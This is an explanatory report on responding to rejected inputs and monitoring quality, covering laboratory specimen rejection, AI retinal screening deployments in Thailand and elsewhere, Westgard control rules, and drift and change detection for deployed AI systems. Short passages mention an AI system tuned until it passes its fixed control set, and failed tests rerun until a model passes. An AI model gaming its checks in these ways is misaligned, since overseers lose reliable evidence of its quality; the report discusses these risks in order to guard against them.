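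A wrong name on a tube is often a sign that someone mixed up two patients, and the person who corrects the label may be the one who made the mistake. The new label adds no evidence about whose blood is in the tube. The study would therefore allow only trivial corrections to blood and urine labels, such as fixing a slight misspelling or a minor error in the date.

The same problem arises when users correct an AI system's input. Suppose the software at the hospital in the wrist X-ray example rejects a file because the name in it doesn't match the request. If a technician can retype the name, the file will pass the check, but the X-ray may still show someone else's wrist. The software should instead ask for new evidence, such as a fresh copy from the X-ray machine's own records. If nobody can establish whose wrist it is, the patient needs another X-ray.

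Other corrections do solve the problem. Retyping the name hides a contradiction, but when the dog's owner adds the missing weight, the system has what it needs to calculate the dose.

Software should repeat its checks after any correction. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that helps someone renew a passport. The agent checks the draft application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field. The successful check is still in the agent's context, the text it works from, but it covered only the earlier draft and doesn't justify submitting the new one. Likewise, if a technician replaces a badly cropped X-ray, the software must check the name in the new file as well as the framing.

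Repeated attempts can also get an unfit input past a check. Suppose each edited copy of a blurred X-ray has an independent 10% chance of passing. A technician who tries five copies then has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9⁵), although none of them shows the bone any better. The hospital should limit the number of attempts and treat edited copies as the same input. A newly taken X-ray should count as a new input, because it may be sharper.

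### Inputs that nobody can replace

A laboratory can't casually ask for more spinal fluid or another brain biopsy, because repeating either procedure puts the patient at risk. The VCU Department of Pathology defines irreplaceable specimens as those that are critical to the patient's care and that nobody can collect again. Its list also includes timed specimens, such as all the urine from one 24-hour period.

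A doctor in the laboratory, such as the pathology resident at VCU, usually decides whether to test such a specimen. Under Munson Healthcare's *Specimen Rejection Policy* (2021), the medical director decides whether an unacceptable specimen is irretrievable. Staff may then accept the specimen once someone has completed a problem resolution form, and the doctor who ordered the test may consult a pathologist. The specimen is still unfit after approval, so the report must describe its condition, as US regulations require.

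Some AI inputs can't be replaced. For example, a surgeon may have already set a broken wrist when someone notices that the only X-ray of the original break is blurred. The hospital could let a radiologist approve running the model on it anyway. The report should then name the criterion the X-ray failed, the radiologist who made the exception, and the likely direction of the error, which here would be a missed fracture. The exception should not change the cut-off for any other X-ray.

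### Choosing a response

An AI system has five main ways to respond to an input that fails a check.

| Response | When it suits | Example from the X-ray hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again, with a specific instruction | The sender can fix the fault soon and at little cost | The side view is missing, so the software asks for it |
| Give a qualified result | Tests have shown how large the error may be and in which direction | A slightly blurred X-ray, with a comment that the model may have missed a fracture |
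| Answer only the unaffected part | The fault matters for one task but not for another | The software reports the cast and withholds the fracture reading |
| Hand over to a person | A person could do better than the model, and has time | A child's wrist, which a radiologist can read |
| Stop | No available response would be reliable, or going ahead could do harm | A software fault is shrinking every X-ray |

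The choice depends largely on how hard it is to get a new input. If an X-ray is blurred and the patient is still in the room, taking another takes a few minutes, so asking again is usually best. If the patient has gone home, returning could mean a journey and the loss of a day's pay, so a qualified result or a radiologist's reading may be better. In an emergency, the hospital can send the blurred X-ray to a radiologist while a technician takes another.

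Handing a rejected input to a person helps only if that person can learn something the model can't. A radiologist may see a wrist fracture through mild blur in an X-ray, but can't see one that lies outside the image. That case needs a doctor who can examine the wrist or order another X-ray.

A system can also combine responses. For the question about the payphone call, a good reply gave the minimum cost and asked for the missing price. Requests for missing information need to be specific because users often don't know which facts matter. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes chatbots that identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but did worse with volunteers because of how the volunteers asked their questions. "How much does the dog weigh?" will probably get a more useful reply than "Please provide more details."

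An agent that stops partway through a task also has to list what it has already done. If it has canceled a flight but can't book the new one, the traveler needs to know that the old booking is gone.

### Retinal screening in Thailand

Some of the best evidence on what happens after an AI system rejects an input comes from clinics that screen for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. A nurse or technician photographs the patient's eyes, and the AI system looks for signs of disease. If a photograph is too poor to judge, clinics call the photograph ungradable and the result non-diagnostic.

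Google tested one of these systems in 11 Thai clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the clinics could not always achieve the image quality the system required.

MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that patients had been waiting up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs, while the AI system could in principle answer in less than ten minutes. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses who believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes wasted time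 retaking or editing them.

Many of these rejections may have been correct, since the photographs were poor, but the clinics lacked a good remedy. Referred patients had to find transport and take time off work, when better lighting might have prevented many of the rejections. The Google team considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

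A larger Thai study ran from December 2018 to March 2020. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) report in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* that 2,412 of its 7,651 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. According to a review in Retinal Physician, the share of images rejected in this study was 8% to 39%. Very few of the patients referred in an earlier AI screening project at Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok went to see a doctor, according to the entry for the hospital's later trial on MedPath, a directory of clinical trials.

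The new trial added a system for tracking referrals. Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues describe it in *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) summarize its results in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a review of six studies. Patients received text reminders a few days before their appointments, and 89.1% of those referred attended.

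It is less clear how much the new system improved attendance. The review gives attendance in the comparison group, whose photographs nurses graded, as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another. If the second figure is correct, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The reminders may also have contributed more to any improvement than the AI did.

### How often photographs fail

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 report very different failure rates. In Spain, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) found only 4 of 1,996 photographs (0.2%) ungradable, even without drops to widen the patients' pupils. In the Thai trial with the reminders, the figure was 58.3%. Both programs used the same model of camera, so that can't explain the gap. Their AI systems were different, and their patients, staff and rooms must have differed too.

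Other results fall in between. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026) reports that researchers excluded 3.0% of eyes in a Chinese program because of poor images. That figure leaves out the 5.4% of patients who never completed the required photographs. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) found that 26.7% of images taken in Liberia were ungradable. Even among patients without eye conditions that prevented good photographs, 11.7% had no gradable eye. A clinic planning its referrals needs the number of patients without a result, including those who never finished the photographs.

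An ungradable photograph may be a sign of disease. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) notes that about half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye problem. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study in India, found that human graders couldn't grade 50 of 686 eyes. Of those 50, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens. The AI system rejected only four eyes, none of which had a cataract.

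That system had a low rejection rate, but it gave results for eyes that people couldn't assess. Patients with cataracts could therefore miss the referral that a rejection would have triggered. *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera* (2026) reports a similar problem in Brazil. A specialist found the photographs of ten patients inconclusive, but the AI system gave all ten a result, eight of them negative. A clinic should never record a rejection as "no disease found", and if a second photograph fails too, someone should examine the eye.

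### Drops and a second photograph

A common remedy for a rejected retinal photograph is to give the patient drops that widen the pupils, which lets more light into the eye, and take another photograph during the same visit. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) cites a study in which 1,052 photographs were good enough for the AI system, but only 580 of them (55%) were gradable without drops.

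Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US hospital group, at first used an AI system without this second step. *Risk Factors for Nondiagnostic Imaging in a Real-World Deployment of Artificial Intelligence* (Shou, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) reports that 123 of 241 patients (51%) got a non-diagnostic result. The trial that led to the system's US approval included eye drops after a failed photograph, so the clinics had left out part of the tested procedure.

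A rough calculation shows how much a second photograph could matter. In one US study in the review by Leigh and colleagues, 55.4% of referred patients saw an eye specialist within a year. If 51 of 100 patients need a referral and attend at that rate, about 23 are not examined within the year. If drops made the photographs of 40 of the 51 readable, only 11 would need a referral because of a failed photograph, and about five would miss the examination. The figure of 40 is invented, but even a much less successful second attempt would spare many patients a trip to a specialist.

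Pupil-dilating drops take time to work and temporarily blur the patient's vision, so Shou and colleagues propose giving them at the start only to patients whose photographs are likely to fail. Each extra ten years of age roughly doubled the odds of a non-diagnostic result. Smoking and type 1 diabetes also raised the odds, although the estimate for diabetes was very imprecise (between 1.45 and 23.4 times the odds). The prediction model's AUROC was 0.76, so a clinic using it would still give some patients unnecessary drops and miss others who need them. It would therefore have to keep offering a second photograph as a backup.

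Some clinics rarely need drops. In *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, Atta (2026) reports on an Ontario clinic where only 3 of 202 patients had them, although the average age was 71. Another 13 patients (6.4%) couldn't complete the screening and were referred to an eye clinic instead. The 42 patients who showed signs of disease were also referred, so failed examinations accounted for about a quarter of the 55 referrals.

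### Do patients reach the eye clinic?

Leigh and colleagues found that referred patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening as under the usual arrangements, but the six studies varied widely. In two of them, the usual arrangement was to refer everyone with diabetes without a screening result, and people with no reason to worry are probably less likely to go. Three of the studies also referred patients whose images were ungradable, so their attendance rates include both these patients and those with signs of disease.

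Patients told "we couldn't see your retina" may well attend their eye appointments less often than patients told "you have signs of disease", because the first message is less alarming. Galindez, Wang and colleagues found in *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* that even among patients with a positive result in New Orleans, 29.8% missed their eye appointment.

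A 2023 Stanford study, *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, provides tentative evidence on follow-up. When the AI system worked alone, 35.5% of patients with a referable result went to the university's eye institute, compared with 11.7% in a workflow that combined AI with human readers and counted ungradable images as referable. But results in the combined workflow took up to seven days, versus 48 hours for the AI alone, so the delay may have mattered more than the type of result. Many patients also went elsewhere. With the AI alone, 69.2% saw an ophthalmologist at the institute or elsewhere within 90 days.

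A randomized trial in Rwanda, included in the review by Leigh and colleagues, isolated the effect of delay. Of the patients who received their AI result immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who received it three to five days later. The trial excluded ungradable images, but telling patients about a rejection immediately would probably also improve attendance, because staff can explain it and book the appointment before the patient leaves.

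More recently, Johns Hopkins referred patients after either a positive or a non-diagnostic result. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (*Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, 2026) studied 3,745 patients and found that more African-American patients reached an eye specialist where the program was in place. They call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. The finding is still encouraging because African-American patients have tended to have fewer eye examinations and to arrive with more severe disease.

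Follow-up calls are another way to find people who don't attend. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2025) describes a program in northern India that told patients with ungradable images to visit the district hospital, then phoned them a month later to check whether they had gone.

### Reviewers' time and unread warnings

Handing rejected inputs to people works only while they can keep up. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists in 2020, and aimed to screen 60% of these patients each year. If an AI system rejected the eye photographs of one in five of the 2.7 million people screened, each specialist would receive 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 per working day.

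The choice of AI system can make a large difference to this workload. Retinal Physician's review describes a test of eight systems on photographs from an English screening program. If used for the 2.2 million people screened in England each year, the best system would leave about 500,000 people for human graders and the worst about 1.6 million. These totals include everyone the system flagged for disease. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) found that AI left specialists with 7% to 17% of images to review, depending on the disease and the reviewer.

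Even a small daily shortfall in reviewing rejected inputs soon causes a long wait. If a hospital's software rejects 50 X-rays a day and its radiologist has time to review 40, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days it reaches 200, which is a week's work for the radiologist. The hospital should decide in advance which cases to review first and what to do when the queue is full. If the software starts accepting more X-rays because the queue is full, the hospital has changed its cut-off without considering the errors that will follow.

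Reviewers may also trust the model too much. *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a review of 74 studies that found automation bias, a tendency to trust computers over people, in healthcare and other fields. A radiologist who sees the model's tentative "no fracture" first may look less carefully. It is safer to show the radiologist the X-ray and the reason for the rejection first, and to reveal the model's reading only after they have recorded their own.

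Automation bias also means that a warning may not protect users. A doctor can read "no fracture" and skip the comment below it, which is why Lippi and Cadamuro suggested replacing the result with "see comment". A hospital can measure whether its comments work. If doctors order another X-ray after 5% of results with a comment recommending one, and after 4% of similar results without it, the comment has almost no effect. The hospital should then withhold such results or make doctors acknowledge the comment before seeing them. It should also not put the same warning on every result, since people soon stop reading it.

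### Rejection messages and records

A rejection message should identify the check that failed, explain why the fault matters and tell the user how to fix it. For the X-ray model, it might be:

"The model has not checked this wrist for a fracture. The side view is too blurred (5 pixels; the limit is 3), and the blur could hide a fracture. Please take the side view again with the wrist resting on the support. If the patient can't keep still, call the duty radiologist."

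The first sentence matters because a user might take the absence of a finding as good news. The last sentence gives the technician something to do if a second X-ray would probably fail too.

The reason must also be true. Alglave and Cousot show that software can safely report a reason only if it holds in every situation that fits what the software observed. For example, if the software finds no file, "You didn't attach an image" may be false, because the user may have attached one that was lost on the way. "No image arrived" is true in either case, and doesn't lead the user to look for a mistake they didn't make.

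Laboratories also record whom they told. Kaiser Permanente's *Specimen Rejection Process* requires staff to phone about every specimen they reject from a hospital inpatient. They record a rejection code, the full names of the caller and the person called, and the date and time. They must also log each specimen before rejecting it, so it appears in the laboratory's count. MACL's *Unacceptable Specimens*, another laboratory procedure, includes tracking the request for a new specimen.

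An AI operator could keep a similar record. This one is for the blurred X-ray:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Side view for request 4471, received at 14:02 |
| Failed check | Blur: 5 pixels, limit 3 (code Q2) |
| Reason | Blur could hide a fracture |
| Remedy requested | New side view, with the wrist supported |
| Person notified | Ana Ruiz, technician, on screen at 14:02; confirmed at 14:04 |
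| Software | Blur check 2.1, fracture model 5.3 |
| Outcome | New side view received at 14:11 and accepted |

A message on the screen is enough if the technician is looking at it. If the X-ray arrives overnight from another clinic, the message may sit unread until morning, so someone needs to call. CAP Today reports that 80% of the laboratories in a later College of American Pathologists study already required a phone call when they canceled a test because of a fault before the analysis. In the Evans syndrome case, such a call might have told the doctors that the analyzer had blocked a dangerously high potassium result.

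The rejection should stay open until a replacement arrives or a doctor decides the patient no longer needs the test. For an urgent X-ray, the software could alert a second person if neither has happened within 15 minutes. The laboratories in the 78-institution study could have used a similar alert for the roughly 1,000 specimens that nobody replaced within six hours.

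## Detecting when the whole system has gone wrong

If an analyzer starts reading every potassium sample 0.3 mmol/L too high, most of the results will still look plausible and pass the usual checks. Laboratories look for such faults by measuring control samples, whose correct results are known, alongside the patients' samples.

The federal regulations in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* normally require US laboratories to run at least two control materials with different concentrations on each day they measure patients' samples. A test that gives a yes-or-no answer needs one positive and one negative control. Staff must process the controls in the same way as patients' samples, and the laboratory must get acceptable control results before it reports any patient's result.

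### Control charts

A laboratory first measures each control material many times while the analyzer is working well, and calculates the mean and standard deviation (SD). It then converts each new reading into a distance from the mean:

z = (reading − mean) / SD

Staff plot these distances on a Levey-Jennings chart, which has lines at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side of the mean.

Suppose one potassium control has a mean of 4.00 mmol/L and an SD of 0.06, and another has a mean of 6.00 and an SD of 0.09. This morning's readings are 4.15 and 6.20, which are 2.5 and 2.2 SD above their means. Either reading alone could easily be chance, but two readings this high together are suspicious.

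James Westgard and colleagues published a set of rules for such cases in 1981. Westgard, in *“Westgard Rules” and Multirules*, defines them as follows.

| Rule | Broken when | Kind of error it mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | One reading is more than 2 SD from the mean | Either kind, with many false alarms |
| 1-3s | One reading is more than 3 SD from the mean | Random error, and large systematic errors |
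| 2-2s | Two readings in a row are more than 2 SD from the mean on the same side | Systematic error |
| R-4s | In one run, one reading is more than 2 SD too high and another more than 2 SD too low | Random error |
| 4-1s | Four readings in a row are more than 1 SD from the mean on the same side | Systematic error |
| 10x | Ten readings in a row are on the same side of the mean | Small, lasting systematic error |

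A systematic error moves all readings in one direction, for example because a reagent has deteriorated. A random error makes them scatter more widely, for example because air bubbles get into some of the samples. The two potassium controls break the 2-2s rule, so staff would stop the run, withhold the patients' results and look for a fault that raises every reading. They would run the controls again after the repair.

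These rules work only if the laboratory calculates the SD from its own measurements. Sten Westgard (2025), in *What we get rong about Westgard Rules*, warns that manufacturers' ranges are often too wide. If the ranges are twice as wide as they should be, the 1-3s rule becomes a 1-6s rule, and the chance that one control detects a 4 SD shift falls from 84% to 2%.

### Error detection and false rejection

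Two probabilities describe how well a rule works. The probability of error detection is the chance of rejecting a run that has an error beyond the method's usual scatter, and the probability of false rejection is the chance of rejecting a run that has only the usual scatter. James Westgard, in *QC*, recommends aiming for an error detection probability of at least 0.90 and a false rejection probability of at most 0.05.

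The 1-2s rule misses the target for false rejection as soon as a laboratory uses more than one control. When the analyzer is working well, 95.45% of readings fall within 2 SD of the mean. The chance that at least one of N readings falls outside is:

1 − 0.9545ᴺ

When nothing is wrong, the chance that at least one control falls outside its 2 SD limits is 4.6% for one control, 8.9% for two, 13.0% for three and 17.0% for four. Westgard's figures are about 5%, 9%, 14% and 18%. The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer who compares 40 independent test scores with 2 SD limits before each release. At least one score would fall outside its limits in 84% of good releases.

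Wider limits reduce false alarms but miss more errors. If a fault raises the readings on both of a laboratory's controls by 2 SD, half of the readings will be above the 2 SD line and 15.9% above the 3 SD line, based on the normal distribution table in Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs*.

| Rule, with two controls | Chance of detecting the shift | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2s | 1 − 0.5² = 75% | 8.9% |
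| 1-3s | 1 − 0.841² = 29% | 0.5% |
| 1-3s and 2-2s together | 0.292 + 0.341² = 41% | 0.6% |

The 0.341² in the last row is the chance that both readings fall between 2 and 3 SD, which breaks only the 2-2s rule. Adding this rule raises detection from 29% to 41% and hardly affects false rejections.

A 41% chance of detecting the shift in a single run is far below the target of 90%, but a lasting fault can also be detected in later runs. The chance of detecting it at least once in five runs is 93% (1 − 0.59⁵). By then the laboratory may have released many wrong results.

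A 2 SD shift may also be harmless. The earlier figures for potassium were an analytical variation of 1.40% and a total allowable error of 7.4%, so a 2 SD shift would change results by only 2.8%. The allowable error is about 5.3 times the analytical variation, a ratio that laboratories call the Sigma metric. Larger shifts are easier to detect, and with two controls the 1-3s rule alone has a 97% chance of detecting a shift of 4 SD. A precise method therefore needs fewer rules.

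After the first few rules, adding more brings little benefit. *An Analysis of Multirules for Monitoring Assay Quality Control* (Walker, Pearson and Schmidt, 2020) simulated a laboratory with one control per run. The 1-3s and 2-2s rules together detected a 2 SD shift in 24% of runs. Adding 4-1s raised this to 29%, while 10x and R-4s added almost nothing. R-4s is a rule for scatter, so it was unlikely to help detect a shift.

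Walker and colleagues also argue that the official definition of false rejection is too narrow, because it excludes alarms about real but trivial shifts. With all five rules, a shift of 1 SD set off an alarm in 7.7% of runs, compared with 0.6% when nothing had changed. If a 1 SD shift doesn't matter to patients, these alarms waste as much time as alarms set off when nothing has changed.

### Why the 2 SD warning disappeared

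Before 1981, laboratories commonly stopped a run whenever one control was outside 2 SD. The original Westgard procedure turned this rule into a warning. When a control was outside 2 SD, staff checked the other rules and stopped the run only if it broke one of them.

In *What the Warning Rule Misses*, Sten Westgard (2023) gives two reasons for the compromise. Laboratories were used to watching the 2 SD line, and staff who plotted readings on paper didn't have time to check every rule for every point. But the compromise missed some errors. For example, four readings in a row at 1.5 SD break the 4-1s rule, but nobody would have checked because none had crossed the 2 SD line.

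Software can check every rule each time, so the 2 SD warning no longer saves work. Westgard's current recommendations have dropped it. An Italian laboratory society also wants to abandon it, according to *Internal Quality Control in Medical Laboratories* (2025).

Some laboratories still use the warning rule. *When is it time to Wean yourself off Warning Rules?* (Westgard, 2025) describes a laboratory that runs more than 900 controls a day and gets about 100 warnings, which five technologists have to review. Westgard attributes the warnings to normal variation. However, if the 900 are single readings, chance would explain only about 41 of the warnings, so some of the others may have had real causes. Staff who review 20 warnings each, most of them meaningless, could easily miss the ones with real causes.

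Many laboratories respond to a warning by remeasuring the control, then trying a fresh bottle, until it passes. A single planned repeat is easier to defend than Westgard suggests. If a laboratory with two controls rejects a run only when both the original pair and the repeat pair break the 1-2s rule, it falsely rejects 0.8% of runs (0.089²) and detects a 2 SD shift 56% of the time (0.75²). That detection rate is higher than the 41% for 1-3s and 2-2s, although it takes extra measurements. But if staff allow up to five attempts, detection falls to 24%, and with no limit they will eventually accept any run. An AI developer who reruns a failed test until the model passes will likewise end up accepting a faulty model.

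### Control inputs for an AI system

A hospital with a wrist X-ray model could keep a fixed set of X-rays with known correct outcomes. The set would include fractures, healthy wrists and unfit X-rays that the system should reject. The hospital would run the set through the live system every morning and after every change to the model, the prompt or the equipment. US laboratories must similarly run controls before they resume testing after a complete change of reagents, major maintenance or the replacement of a critical part.

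Some of the controls should be close to the cut-offs. If the blur limit is 3 pixels, X-rays with 2.8 and 3.2 pixels of blur will reveal a small change in the check, but the check would still reject one with 10 pixels even if it had become much too lenient. The international laboratory standard ISO 15189 likewise calls for control concentrations close to the levels at which doctors make decisions.

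Two incidents at Anthropic show why the controls have to go through the live system and cover many situations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting about 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. The company's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

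When the bug affected 0.8% of requests, there would have been only a 55% chance that any of 100 control inputs went to the wrong server. When it affected 16%, about 16 of them would have.

In the later incident, in spring 2026, three product changes affected the coding tool Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one change contained a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test that starts a fresh session for each question would never trigger it. Another change told the model to write shorter replies. It passed several weeks of testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

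These cases also show where the comparison with laboratories is weak. Two controls can be enough for an analyzer because a deteriorated reagent usually affects all samples similarly, but an AI fault may affect only children's X-rays, or only sessions that have been idle. If a fault affects 1% of inputs at random, the hospital needs about 300 controls to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. If the fault affects only children's X-rays, the hospital can't detect it with adult X-rays, however many it uses.

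AI errors also aren't normally distributed around a mean. Many image models give exactly the same output each time they receive the same file, so the SD of repeated readings is zero and the Westgard rules can't be applied. Any difference in output shows that something has changed, and staff have to judge whether the change matters. They should compare the answers one by one, because a new version may get 95 of 100 controls right, just like the old one, but miss five fractures that the old one found.

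A model may also handle familiar controls better than new inputs. The control X-rays may have entered its training data, or developers may have adjusted the system until it passed. Laboratories have a related problem, since a manufactured control doesn't always behave like a patient's blood. The hospital can keep its control set away from the developers and replace part of it each month. It can run the old and new X-rays together for a while so that staff don't mistake a change in the set for a change in the model.

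### Changes that nobody announced

A laboratory knows when it opens a new batch of reagent, but a company that rents a language model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to find out. They send the model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely first words of a reply. These vary slightly from one request to the next even if nothing has changed, so the method averages several requests. It then compares the averages from two dates:

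S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

To see how large S could be by chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the requests from both dates into two random groups and recalculates S each time. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the original, the model has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. Its AUROC for detecting the alterations was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. Hourly monitoring with the method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. They also monitored 189 live services for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking.

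Only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace return these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes searching for inputs on which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters the mix of replies, then sending those inputs regularly. Neither method shows whether a change has made the model worse, so the buyer should run the full set of controls after an alarm.

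### Charting the rejection rate

Control inputs show how the system handles known cases. The hospital should also chart the share of real inputs that it rejects each day. If the usual rate is 4% and 500 X-rays arrive each day, the standard deviation is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

The 3 SD limits are therefore about 1.4% and 6.6%. The software should raise an alarm if it rejects fewer than 7 or more than 33 X-rays in a day. Chance alone would trigger this alarm roughly once a year.

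| True rejection rate | Average rejections per day | Chance of an alarm each day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (usual) | 20 | 0.2% |
| 6% | 30 | 25% |
| 8% | 40 | 86% |
| 2% | 10 | 13% |

A falling rejection rate can mean that a check has stopped working, as the Mayo Clinic's hemolysis check did for three tests. Suppose the blur check usually accounts for half of the hospital's rejections, and it crashes and passes every X-ray. The overall rate falls to 2%, and the 3 SD limits have only a 13% chance of detecting the drop on any one day.

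The 4-1s rule works much better here. It signals after four days in a row with 15 or fewer rejections, and has about an 80% chance of doing so in the first four days after the crash. A separate chart for each rejection reason works even better. The blur check normally rejects about ten X-rays a day, so a day with none would almost never happen by chance.

Daily charts need enough inputs. With 50 X-rays a day, the lower limit would be below zero, so even a day with no rejections would not raise an alarm. A small clinic could chart a week at a time. Daily rejection rates may also vary more than the formula allows, for instance because different technicians work at weekends. The hospital should then calculate the SD from its own daily rates.

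The chart alone can't show whether the inputs or the system changed, but the control inputs can help to separate the two.

| | Controls give their usual results | Controls give different results |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejection rate rises** | The inputs have probably become worse, perhaps because of a new clinic or a dirty detector | A check may have become too strict and started rejecting fit controls |
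| **Rejection rate falls** | Technicians may be taking better X-rays, or they may have found a way around a check | A check may have stopped working and started accepting unfit controls |

### Quality control from patients' results

Laboratories also use patients' results to monitor the analyzer. If thousands of patients have their sodium measured each month, the average shouldn't change much from one day to the next. *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC* traces the idea to 1965, when Hoffman and colleagues monitored the average of normal results. Modern software often uses a moving average that gives more weight to recent results:

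New average = λ × new result + (1 − λ) × old average

A larger λ makes the average react faster but also fluctuate more. The method works between control runs, when a laboratory may release hundreds of results, and avoids the problem of control materials that don't behave like real blood.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control*, describe a fault that their Beijing hospital's controls missed. The hospital tests patients for an antibody linked to thyroid disease. It ran controls twice a day using the 1-3s, 2-2s and R-4s rules, and compared each new batch of reagent with the old one on ten patients' samples. In 2024, a faulty batch passed all these checks even though it contained small, hard-to-see clots and its vials differed from one another.

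The problem was clear from the share of positive results among people having routine health checks. That share had averaged 11.0% a month, with daily alarm limits of 3.4% and 17.8%, but it averaged 30.0% in June and 52.5% in July. The standard deviation of the daily rates also rose from 2.4 to 11.7 and then 18.1 percentage points. The laboratory replaced the batch, recalled reports and retested samples.

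Ma and colleagues analyzed the daily rates retrospectively, so the case shows that the rates could have revealed the problem, but not that the laboratory acted on them in time. An automatic chart would probably have raised an alarm in early June.

The X-ray hospital could chart how often its model reports a fracture. If the usual rate is 20%, the 3 SD limits for a sample of 500 readings are 14.6% and 25.4%. An icy week could cause enough fractures to push the rate over the upper limit even if nothing is wrong with the model, just as a busy kidney ward can raise a laboratory's average creatinine.

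*A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 384,730 creatinine results. Using only results from departments with low averages and comparing three measuring systems improved the detection of small errors. A hospital that runs its model on several servers could compare fracture rates across them in the same way, since icy weather should affect all of them about equally.

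Patient-based control doesn't replace control samples. Sten Westgard warns that it takes a lot of customizing and can produce even more false alarms if a laboratory sets it up badly.

### Drift in deployed AI systems

AI researchers use the word drift for changes in the data or in how the data relate to the right answer. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds:

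| Kind | What changes | Example for the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | A new clinic sends more elderly patients |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | Ice causes more fractures |
| Concept drift | The right answer for the same input | New guidelines change what counts as a fracture |

Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately whether the data have changed and whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. A program can test the data without correct answers, but measuring performance requires them, and they may arrive weeks later or never. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

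More monitors mean more false alarms, as with control samples. If a hospital runs 20 independent monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, it will get at least one on 18% of days.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) recorded every use of four clinical AI systems. The most serious problem involved BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Its average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last lactate blood test rose from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. Doctors order more tests when they are worried, so the model had apparently learned to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign of lower risk.

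Earlier tests had suggested that the effect was minor, but they excluded times when important measurements were missing. The system accepted an old lactate result that was unfit to use, and the low score was a silent failure. The hospital could have prevented this failure by limiting the age of lactate results, as with the 8-hour limit for potassium samples. A drift alarm might never have gone off, because the fault was there from the start.

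The same records showed that BEACON produced 16.5% of its alarms in the first hour after admission, at similar rates for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable. So the unit now also withholds alerts during that hour.

The Bern team also used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to monitor the gap between the model's AUROC for men and for women. Such a chart adds up small deviations so that a lasting change becomes visible:

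New sum = max(0, old sum + deviation − allowance)

The allowance, a small fixed amount, brings the sum back towards zero when nothing is wrong. In February 2026 the sum reached 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell. Noori and colleagues think small numbers of patients caused the spike, so it was probably a false alarm.

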